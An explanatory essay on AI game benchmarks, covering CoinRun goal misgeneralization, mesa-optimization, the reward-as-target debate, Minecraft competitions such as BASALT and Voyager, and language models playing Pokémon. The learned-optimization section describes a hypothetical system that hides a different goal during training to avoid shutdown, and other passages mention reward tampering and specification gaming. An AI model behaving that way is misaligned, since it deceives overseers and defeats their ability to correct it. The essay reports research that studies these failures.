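After training on 100 levels, the IMPALA and DQN networks both solved almost all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the IMPALA network did almost as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on, while the DQN network still did slightly worse on new levels even with 16,000. In a maze game, a sizeable gap between training mazes and new ones remained even after training on 20,000 mazes.

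A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a collection of 16 Atari-style games that included CoinRun. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Training on that many took too much computation for routine use, so the team recommended training on 500 levels and testing on new ones.

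One Procgen experiment imitated the Atari setup by giving agents the levels in a fixed order. An agent started each episode on the first level and moved on whenever it succeeded. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to new ones. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition based on Procgen that added four games made for the evaluation.

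### Moving the coin

Procgen's test levels are new, but they come from the same generator as the training levels, so they can't show whether an agent depends on something the generator never varies. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward on every level. The 2018 study included a harder variant with coins scattered over platforms, but the team trained separate agents for it. The results therefore didn't show what an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun would do with a coin in an unusual place.

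In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps with the coin in its usual position at the end of the level, then moved it to random places the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents' skills carried over to the new levels but their apparent goal was the wrong one.

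An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs. Their agents scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

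Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failures by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and reduced them further by doing so in a larger share. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level.

This remedy depends on the unusual levels being common enough to matter, because ordinary training maximises average reward. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and moves in one level in a thousand. An agent that always runs right then loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, so training barely corrects it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on regret instead:

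regret of a policy on a level = best possible reward on that level − the policy's reward

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Missing a coin adds 10 points of regret, however rare the level is. The paper proves that an agent can come close to the highest average reward and still misgeneralize its goal, but not if it comes close to minimax regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods did better than random variation, though they didn't always find the minimax policy. Designers still have to think of moving the coin, because the method needs a level generator that can move it.

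### Why the agents learned to go right

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute correlates with reward during training and is easier to learn. In CoinRun, the screen follows the player, so the coin is out of sight for most of a level. Until it appears, even a player that wanted the coin would have to run right, so an agent that never learns to recognise the coin does just as well.

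The variety of Procgen's levels also contributed to the failure. An agent trained on only a few levels may memorise sequences of moves and fail outright on new levels. Training on varied levels prevents this and produces an agent skilled enough to reach the wrong place reliably. Delfosse and colleagues conclude from CoinRun that varied levels and graphics may not be enough to prevent misalignment, a term they also apply to the *Pong* agents that followed the opponent's paddle.

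Langosco and colleagues then tried other games. In one, they trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They next trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Making the region larger helped, but the mice kept relying on location until it was quite large.

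In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. In the test, the agent could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designers cared about shape. Nothing in training indicated whether they wanted lines or yellow things, and a person without instructions might also have chosen the gem.

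In the last example, the agent learned to pursue keys, which were useful only for opening chests. Each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

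### Failing at a task and doing another one well

Many of the altered Atari games made agents play badly in every respect. Researchers call this a capability failure and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, a second player, controlled by a program, often visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and earned a reward near zero. When they instead made the second player visit the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully, collected repeated penalties and did far worse than random play.

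Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by three conditions in the new situation:

- The agent is capable of achieving the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does not fit that goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

They call an agent "capable" of a task if a little extra training or prompting would be enough to make it do the task well, and they describe this definition as provisional. The agent doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want to pursue it. Specification gaming results from a flawed reward, but the CoinRun agent's reward was correct, and the agent earned little of it once the coin moved.

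The two failures can also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world would probably reduce capability failures. But if its model of reward is biased, the same improvement could make the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal.

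Because their definition doesn't mention rewards, Shah and colleagues could apply it outside reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns. Each example included questions to the user about both values, followed by the answer. Given the problem 6 + 2, Gopher responded "What's 6?", although the instructions said to give the answer once all the values were known. It behaved as if the task were to ask at least one question before answering.

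Their simplest example, a program that books flights for a user called Alice, shows why correct training data may not be enough. The program gives each flight a score:

score = a × price + b × stops + c × night

Here "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. The program looks for values of a, b and c that explain Alice's past choices. Her true values are −1, −5 and −3, because she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. In one of the training examples she chose the first of these three flights:

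| Price | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's values | Score with 1, −5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |

Her choice also scores highest on the values in the last column, though they describe someone who likes expensive night flights. The other training example fits both sets of values too. Suppose Alice then chooses between two non-stop flights, one by day at a price of 3 and one by night at 9. The day flight scores higher on her own values (−3 to −12), but the night flight scores higher on the program's (11 to 3). The training data was correct, but it fit two very different goals.

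Shah and colleagues also include image classifiers, such as one that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. This is a very loose use of the word "goal", and "relied on a misleading cue" would describe the classifier equally well. They are more doubtful about InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative even when the answer is harmful, but the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so it may have learned what they rewarded. Most of the other examples were built to produce the failure, so, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, they provide little evidence of how common it is.

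### Learned optimization

Alignment researchers had discussed this kind of failure before anyone had demonstrated it. Langosco and colleagues trace the discussion back to at least 2016 and repeat a standard comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people mostly care about things like food and love, which used to go along with having descendants.

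The fullest early account was *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. It considers what would happen if training produced a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches among possible actions for the ones that best serve some objective. Training might produce a mesa-optimizer when nobody wanted one, and its objective might differ from the one it was trained on. Researchers call the second problem inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right objective to train on, and the boat in *CoastRunners* was trained on the wrong one.

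The CoinRun experiments are evidence that training on a correct reward can produce a policy that competently does something else. Langosco and colleagues state that the experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, which is a stronger claim. A network could run right and jump over obstacles without searching through possible plans. Hubinger and colleagues had called their own work on mesa-optimization "still only speculative".

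The larger worry concerns much more capable systems. Shah and colleagues compare a system that does what its designers intend with one that has a different goal but knows that bad behaviour would get it shut down. Both would behave identically during training, so researchers could not tell them apart by their training scores. The comparison is hypothetical, and none of the paper's experiments produced the second kind of system.

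### Whether such an agent has a goal

The CoinRun agent usually acts as if its goal is to reach the end of the level, but other descriptions fit its behavior equally well. It might be heading for the wall that stands beside the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

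The agent was trained with PPO, which uses two components: an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin is normally found. In a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to these estimates. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin, so it isn't obvious which component contains the agent's goal, if it has one.

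Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had already examined the inside of a CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They identified parts of the network that respond to particular hazards, edited its weights to make the agent blind to some of them, and checked which hazards caused the edited agents to fail. This is stronger evidence than a heat map. It shows that the network had learned to detect specific hazards, but not that it had a goal. They also suggest that networks become easier to interpret when their training levels are more varied, and they found some support for this by comparing interpretability with generalization.

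*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Alex Turner and colleagues, looks for a goal more directly. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks, placing the cheese at random within a top-right region whose size differed for each network. Turner and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with a five-by-five region. In new mazes, its mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. The researchers found 11 channels, or groups of units, that track where the cheese is, and they could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activity in these channels. The network therefore contains something like a target that affects the mouse's route, but this target competes with a tendency to go to the corner.

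Turner expects networks in the early and middle stages of training to consist of "contextually activated heuristics", learned responses that different situations trigger, rather than one line of reasoning about a single objective. On this view, the mouse has one tendency to approach cheese and another to approach the corner, and the maze affects which is stronger. This account also fits the agent distracted by pictures of keys, and perhaps the disagreement between the CoinRun agent's actor and critic.

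Describing an agent by a single goal still helps predict its behaviour. Anyone who knows that the CoinRun agent "wants" to go right can predict most of what it will do in a new level. But that description came from watching the agent after training, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't predict which of several possible goals an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on that prediction, comparing agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 changed environments, to see how far the pipeline determines an agent's behaviour in them.

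### Whether agents pursue reward

While Langosco and colleagues were testing agents in levels where the coin had been moved, Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind were much more optimistic about reward. Their paper *Reward is enough* (2021) proposes that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals. They think the exact reward may hardly matter. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might eventually need to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. Their evidence includes Atari agents, which learned to recognise objects and navigate because the games required it.

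CoinRun fits one part of Silver and colleagues' argument, that reward is enough to produce the abilities a task requires. The agents learned to jump and dodge, which the game required, but apparently not to recognise the coin, which it didn't. However, rewarding them for reaching the coin didn't make them pursue it. Silver and colleagues could reply that their argument is about agents that keep learning, while the CoinRun agents had stopped learning before researchers moved the coin.

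Shah and colleagues tested an agent that never stopped learning. It earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was still clumsy, getting better at chopping always earned it more. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long period before learning to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it never recovered.

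*Reward is enough* sets aside the question of how the agent works inside. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner addresses that question for common methods such as PPO. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that training won't generally produce one, because the reward signal makes whatever the agent was just doing more likely in similar situations, rather than being something the agent sees and decides to pursue.

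Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. If the robot later works out what the button does, the robot has no particular reason to press it, because thoughts about the button never led to a reward. Turner also answers the objection that training selects agents for high reward, arguing that if every reward comes from reaching a red object, training selects equally strongly for reaching red objects.

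Paul Christiano, who had worked on learning rewards from human comparisons, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. He thought an agent would learn to care about the task instead only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. The many known cases of specification gaming give this point some support.

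Others disputed how new or how general Turner's claim was. Chris van Merwijk, one of Hubinger's co-authors, thought *Risks from Learned Optimization* already contained the basic point. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but it also treats tampering with the reward as a possible case of goal misgeneralization, which makes seeking reward for its own sake one of the wrong goals an agent might learn.

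The game experiments give Turner's side some support. The CoinRun agent ran past a coin that would have earned it 10 points, so it was not a reward optimizer. But its network had no memory and did not receive the reward as an input, so it could not notice during a test which actions earned reward. The agent that followed the misleading guide is stronger evidence, because it received its past rewards as an input and still kept following the guide. Neither agent had the sophisticated understanding of the world that Christiano's argument assumes.

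## 2016 to 2026: Minecraft and tasks without a score

The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun could tell that the agent had failed because they had decided the game's goal beforehand. In Minecraft, by contrast, players choose whether to use the blocks they dig up to build, farm, travel or fight. Science News' *AI can learn real-world skills from playing StarCraft and Minecraft* points out that the game has no single quest, whereas every StarCraft player is trying to overpower an opponent. Minecraft does have a final monster, the Ender Dragon, but a player can ignore it for years.

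### Malmo and the open world

Microsoft bought Minecraft's developer in 2014 and in 2016 released Project Malmo, software that lets programs play the game and researchers build their own tasks in it. Microsoft presented Malmo as an alternative to contests between people and machines. In a 2017 competition on cooperation, held on the platform, two players could trap a pig together for a large reward, or one could leave through an exit for a small one. An agent therefore had to judge whether its partner was trying to help.

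Other early work used Minecraft to study whether agents could build on skills they had already learned. Caiming Xiong and colleagues at the software company Salesforce taught two agents to pick up a block in a room that contained only that block. Science News reports that when the room held several blocks, the agent that had learned the task as a single skill picked up the right one 29% of the time, while the agent that could use an earlier skill, finding an item, did so 94% of the time.

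Priyam Parashar, a roboticist, trained an agent to fetch a gold block from a second room. Another player then put a glass barrier in the doorway, and the agent worked out how to shatter it. This counted as success in the task, which did not specify whether the glass mattered to anyone. Parashar conceded that a household robot should probably not break through a baby gate.

### A fixed goal returns

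An open world is hard to score, and the best-known Minecraft benchmark soon went back to a fixed goal. The MineRL Diamond competition, first held in 2019, asked for an agent that starts with nothing and obtains a diamond. Only an iron pickaxe can mine a diamond, only a stone pickaxe or better can mine iron ore, and so on back to the first tree. The agent earned a reward the first time it obtained each item in the chain:

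| Item | Reward |
|---|---|
| Log | 1 |
| Planks | 2 |
| Sticks | 4 |
| Crafting table | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 |
| Cobblestone | 16 |
| Furnace | 32 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 |
| Iron ore | 64 |
| Iron ingot | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 |
| Diamond | 1,024 |

The rewards add up to 1,571. An agent that always makes the iron pickaxe but never finds a diamond completes eleven of the twelve steps and gets 547, about a third of the total. An average score is therefore hard to interpret. An agent that finds a diamond in one game out of ten and fails to cut down a tree in the other nine would average 157, far more than the 99 for an agent that makes a stone pickaxe every time.

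The rewards also reveal much of the solution. A newcomer told only to "find a diamond" has to discover that wood leads to stone and stone to iron, while a MineRL agent is rewarded at each stage. Even so, no team's agent found a diamond in 2019. Teams had a large set of recorded human games to learn from, but their agents could practise for only 8 million steps, or about 111 hours of play. The winning average score was about 62, less than an agent would get by making a furnace every time.

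### Routes to the diamond

OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), published in 2022, used Minecraft videos from the internet, which show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. It then trained a network on these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned from the labelled video to predict a player's next action.

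Imitation alone produced an agent that could chop trees and make simple tools. OpenAI then trained it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. The same reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing with a randomly initialized agent, because an agent that presses keys at random hardly ever holds down the mouse button long enough to chop down a tree.

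DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues released in 2023, used no human data. It learns a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, and trains its policy largely on sequences that the model generates. It received 1 point for each of the twelve items. In the first version of the study, 24 of 40 training runs found at least one diamond, in 50 episodes altogether. Each run lasted 100 million steps and each episode at most 36,000, so the runs included at least 111,000 episodes, of which fewer than 0.05% produced a diamond. In the later version, published in *Nature* in 2025, every run found a diamond.

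Dreamer 4 (2025) learned without playing Minecraft. It trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of gameplay that OpenAI had recorded from paid players, then practised inside that model.

| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | About 70,000 hours of online video, 2,000 hours of recorded play | None | About 2,500 hours of recorded play |
| Practice in the game | Yes | Yes, 100 million steps per run | None |
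| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified, with one command to craft an item | Mouse and keyboard |
| Change to the game | None | Blocks break faster | None |
| Episode length | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Diamonds | 20% of episodes | At least one in every run (2025 version) | 0.7% of episodes |

DreamerV3 made its changes because a player in the ordinary game breaks a block by holding a button down, and an agent that still chooses its actions partly at random keeps letting go. But the changes removed part of what VPT had to learn. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) complain in *BEDD* that many methods had "claimed to solve" the diamond task after their designers gave the agent the full state of the game, restricted its actions heavily, or simplified how the world works. "Obtained a diamond" therefore described several different achievements. VPT's is the most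 impressive as play, DreamerV3's is the most impressive as learning from scratch, and Dreamer 4's matters most for anyone who cannot let an untrained agent practise in the real environment. None of the three agents had to work out that a diamond was the goal.

### People as the scoring rule

Alignment researchers wanted Minecraft for the tasks that nobody could score. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks (BASALT), which had no reward function. Its lead organiser, Rohin Shah, was frustrated by the lack of good tests for methods that learn what people want. He later led one of the studies of goal misgeneralization.

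Researchers had been testing such methods on Atari and judging them by the hidden game score. Shah and colleagues objected that an agent can learn much of an Atari game's goal from the game itself. An agent that does the wrong thing often dies or gets stuck, so agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well without ever receiving a reward. In *Hopper*, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop, other researchers gave an agent the same reward at every step. It still reached about a third of expert performance, because it earned more by staying upright for longer. A good score in such a setting is weak evidence that the agent learned anything from human feedback. In Minecraft, by contrast, an agent can stay alive and healthy without building the house someone asked for.

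The organisers also saw a use for this work in law. Legislators can't define "fair" or "beneficial" precisely enough to program, but they might require companies to train a system to match what a reasonable person would call fair. That would need reliable methods for learning from people, and the organisers concede in their proposal that this approach would not settle what to do when reasonable people disagree.

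BASALT has four tasks: find a cave; build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it; build a pen beside a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it; and build a house in the style of the village without harming the village. Since Minecraft has no camera, the agent took its picture by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing the escape key in 2022. Either action ended the episode, and the last view counted as the photograph.

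Each task started as a sentence, and clarifications were then added. Agents may not dig down from the surface to find a cave. Harming the village includes taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. A new house should differ slightly from its neighbours while keeping their style. A person would guess most of these rules, and their number suggests how much a reward function would have had to cover.

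Teams could build their agents however they liked, including by hand, provided they took no extra information from inside the game. The organisers ran every agent in the same new worlds, then showed people two videos at a time and asked which agent had done the task better. A rating system called TrueSkill turned the answers into scores. It treats each agent's skill as a bell curve that moves up after a win, moves further after a surprising win, and narrows with more comparisons.

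The organisers then rescaled the ratings so that no single task would dominate the average:

score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is the agent's rating on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all entrants' ratings on it. The 1 keeps small differences from being exaggerated on tasks that everyone fails about equally badly. If σ were 0.1, dividing by it would turn a lead of 0.1 into a full point.

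### What the competitions found

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while the fourth scored 0.05. Even finding a cave, the task meant to be easiest, was far from solved, and hardly any teams made progress on building a house.

The winning team, KAIROS, owed its place to its score of 2.81 on the waterfall task. Its average on the other three tasks was slightly below zero. Its agent combined learned navigation with hand-written routines. For the cave task, a network trained on about 82,000 labelled images classified what was on the screen, and a script threw the snowball once the network was confident that the agent was in a cave. KAIROS also won a separate prize for the most human-like behaviour, which people likewise judged by comparing videos.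 BASALT's judges were not asked to distinguish scripted behaviour from learned skill, and could not have done so from the videos alone.

The third-placed team, NotYourRL, tried to learn a reward model from comparisons, as researchers had done on Atari. Short of time, the team had a program make the comparisons using a simple rule that ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, the agent's clips above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these rankings with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training the agent with it brought no visible improvement, and the team left it out of its entry. A model can predict such rankings well by recognising what human play looks like, without learning anything about caves or waterfalls.

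The baseline agent, which only imitated recordings of people playing, learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one. Almost every action in the recordings is walking or looking around, so an agent can match nearly all of them without pouring the water that makes the waterfall.

For 2022 the organisers gave teams OpenAI's VPT as a starting point, so agents could already get around. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, compare the entries with two expert players and an agent that acted at random:

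| Task | Time limit | Random agent | Best entry | Better expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 3 minutes | −1.80 | 0.56 | 2.52 |
| Waterfall | 5 minutes | −1.29 | 1.21 | 2.42 |
| Animal pen | 5 minutes | −1.14 | 0.28 | 2.52 |
| House | 12 minutes | −1.16 | 1.11 | 2.34 |

The winner, GoUp, averaged 0.73, while the experts averaged 2.43 and 2.17. GoUp too relied on people's knowledge of the tasks. The team noticed that all four consist of walking around, finding a target and doing something there, so it trained networks to recognise the targets and wrote fixed sequences of actions for building the pillars, walls and doors of a house. The runner-up, UniTeam, searched the recorded games for the moment most like the present one and copied what the player had done next.

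Partly scripted agents won the benchmark two years in a row, although researchers had designed it to encourage learning from human feedback. In 2021 none of the top teams used live feedback from people during training. The organisers had expected some tension between winning and the benchmark's purpose, and gave separate prizes for interesting research. The result is still useful as a measurement, because it shows that on tasks like these, agents could beat the learning methods of the time when people wrote some of their own understanding of the task into the program.

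### Where human judgement failed

The judging in 2021 was too noisy to rank the leaders. TrueSkill's uncertainty for a single entry was typically about 0.7 per task. If the errors on the four tasks were independent, the uncertainty in an entry's average score would be up to 0.35, nearly three times the gap between first place and third. Shah and colleagues accept that a second round of judging might have put the three in a different order. A public leaderboard that ran during the competition, with far fewer comparisons, had produced a completely different ranking from the final one. Teams therefore had almost no reliable information about whether their changes helped.

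Much of the trouble came from comparing two agents that had both failed. If neither agent builds anything that resembles a house, a judge has little basis for choosing between them, and in 2021 about 80% of the answers were draws. In 2022 the share of draws fell to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task. Better agents may explain the drop, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with 65 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which Milani and colleagues say could be responsible.

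The organisers threw out 417 answers from paid workers, about 12% of the total, because the workers had pasted in irrelevant text or repeated themselves. They caught these mainly by requiring a written reason for every choice. Collecting the judgements for one year's competition cost nearly $15,000, which makes this kind of test too expensive for a team that wants to check its agent every day.

Ratings also have meaning only within the group of agents that produced them. KAIROS's 0.67 in 2021 and GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 can't be compared directly, because each measures distance from that year's average entrant. An Atari score, by contrast, stays the same when another agent enters the competition. The organisers later published their 3,049 comparisons and the videos behind them so that researchers could measure new agents against a fixed set of old ones.

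A single verdict also hides which parts of a task an agent did well or badly. The judges answered specific questions too, and from these Milani and colleagues found that GoUp created waterfalls almost as often as the experts but chose poor places for them and took poor pictures. A pass-or-fail test for flowing water would have missed these faults. Milani and colleagues expected the random agent to do badly on every question except which player did the least harm to the village. An agent that accomplishes little may also do little harm, just as the Atari agent avoided losing points in *Tennis* by never serving.

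A more serious worry is that judges may reward the wrong things. The proposal acknowledged this but held that, for the purposes of a competition, teams should aim to please the judges, whatever the organisers cared about. That is a reasonable rule for awarding prizes, but it doesn't ensure that BASALT's score measures how well a task was done. The score depends on the opinion of someone who spent about five minutes on two videos. For tasks such as making a scenic waterfall, this is probably the best standard available, since there is no separate fact for the judge to get wrong. With a pen, however, a judge can be wrong about whether the gate opens.

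Human votes have remained popular as a score. The Coding Love's *This site pits AIs against each other to build Minecraft models* describes MC-Bench, a website where language models write code to build a hot dog or a coffee mug out of blocks, and visitors pick the better one without knowing which model made it. Anyone can judge these builds at a glance, so MC-Bench avoids BASALT's long videos, but it tests much less.

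### Voyager and play by programming

MineDojo, a 2022 benchmark, aimed for breadth instead, with thousands of tasks and a huge collection of videos, wiki pages and forum posts about the game. Milani and colleagues object that it judged success only as yes or no, and that many of its videos contained streamers' overlays or altered versions of Minecraft. But the wiki pages and forum posts drew attention to the enormous amount people have written to explain Minecraft to one another. Earlier efforts to find diamonds had mostly done without these explanations, many of which are in language models' training data.

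Voyager (2023), by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, used that knowledge directly. The language model GPT-4 played by writing short programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library with commands for walking, digging, crafting and fighting. Voyager worked in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a text description of the player's position, belongings and surroundings, and proposes a task that is slightly beyond what the player has done so far.
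2. It writes a program for the task, drawing on earlier programs that seem relevant.
3. The program runs. GPT-4 reads the error messages and the results, and revises the program if necessary.
4. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the task is done. If so, the program goes into the skill library under a description of what it does.

The network's weights never change, so Voyager stores everything it learns in the library, as code that a person can read. When the researchers moved it to a new world and asked for items such as a golden sword or a compass, it made all of them, while the same system without the library sometimes failed. Voyager could take on a new goal from an instruction, which DQN could not attempt.

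Voyager started with GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft, though, including the fact that iron comes after stone. When its designers replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 for writing code, it discovered far fewer items. Voyager also used Mineflayer to handle much of what earlier agents had failed at. A Voyager program could call functions to find the nearest iron ore and walk to it, while VPT had to recognise the ore on the screen and steer towards it with a mouse. Voyager received no images of the screen, so it needed a person's comments to build anything that had to look right.

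### The dragon and KradleBench

MineDojo had named defeating the Ender Dragon, starting with nothing in a new world, as one of its most distant goals. A team of agents did it in October 2026. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four copies of a Google DeepMind coding agent that single objective and left them to divide the work. The agents played through Mineflayer on Easy difficulty, and no one wrote a curriculum or a skill library for them. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they used 2,783 programs and died 605 times, about once every eleven minutes per player. Usage cost about $520.

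Some of the agents' play was resourceful. One agent needed to find the underground stronghold that leads to the dragon, so it threw two Eyes of Ender, which fly towards the stronghold, from different places. It recorded their paths every 50 milliseconds and calculated that the lines crossed at a point 43 metres from the right room. Another agent found a fault in Mineflayer's crafting command in the first twenty minutes and told the others, and the fix ended up in 655 programs. A fifth agent watched for specification gaming and reported none.

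It is harder to say how much of this the agents worked out and how much they remembered. They sheltered from the tall Endermen under ceilings two blocks high, a trick that players have long known and the agents may have remembered. The dragon fight suggests that they worked more of it out, or at least were slow to use what they had read. Any guide to the game explains that ten crystals on top of pillars keep restoring the dragon's health, yet the agents opened the way to the dragon after about 13 hours and recognised what the crystals were doing only after about 21. In between, they died repeatedly, wrote rules for surviving the dragon, and used their programs to read its internal state, which a person at a screen can't do. Faldor and colleagues report only one successful run, so it is not clear how often such a team would win.

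Long runs by a single model have gone less smoothly. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour test, but turned to farming potatoes after a Creeper, an exploding monster, blew it up. Minecraft has no objective of its own, so the farming counts as a lapse only because someone had set the model a goal.

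On KradleBench, a Minecraft benchmark that Kradle announced in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led overall, but a skilled human won at combat. The time agents spend thinking may partly explain this. In the dragon run, each agent's programs ran only about 40% of the time. The agent spent the rest reading results and writing the next program while the monsters kept moving. AlphaStar, by contrast, had superb control in battle but doubtful planning.

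## 2023 to 2026: language models in unfamiliar games

GPT-4 had learned a good deal about Minecraft from text before Voyager used it to play the game. DQN learned *Breakout* only by playing it, so researchers could measure its practice in frames. A language model may have been trained on a game's manual, several walkthroughs and years of forum posts before it makes its first move, and nobody can say how much practice that equals.

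A model that plays a game sensibly from the first minute hasn't necessarily worked anything out if many web pages already explain what the game is about.

### Pokémon with a guide in memory

The Pokémon games became the popular demonstration of language models as players. In these long role-playing games, the player walks from town to town, trains creatures to fight, and collects badges by beating eight gym leaders. The games require little dexterity, which suits a model that takes seconds to choose a button.

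In February 2025 Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*. Claude received images of the screen, pressed buttons through written commands and kept notes. It won three badges, while an older Claude model never left the house where the game begins. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly the same game.

Gemini and Claude played with different harnesses, so their results don't directly rank the models. A harness is the software that feeds a language model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. An independent engineer wrote Gemini's harness, which read the game's memory, gave the model a text map of the places it had explored, and let it pass hard navigation problems to other copies of Gemini with special instructions. The engineer kept improving the harness during the run, and he warned against comparing the result with Claude's.

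Gemini's prior knowledge of Pokémon was useful, but it also led to a mistake that someone who had never heard of the game could not have made. In *Pokémon Blue*, guards block the way into a city in the middle of the map until the player gives them a drink from a vending machine. In the 2004 remakes, they ask for tea instead. Google reported that Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea, which doesn't exist in the version it was playing.

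By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten the remake *FireRed* from screen images alone, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That removes the objection about reading the game's memory, but not the one about walkthroughs. The model also beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after its training data ends. This is better evidence of learning, although people had been writing about the first *Slay the Spire* for years. On a set of small puzzle games that had no written guides, the same model scored 7.8%.

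### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

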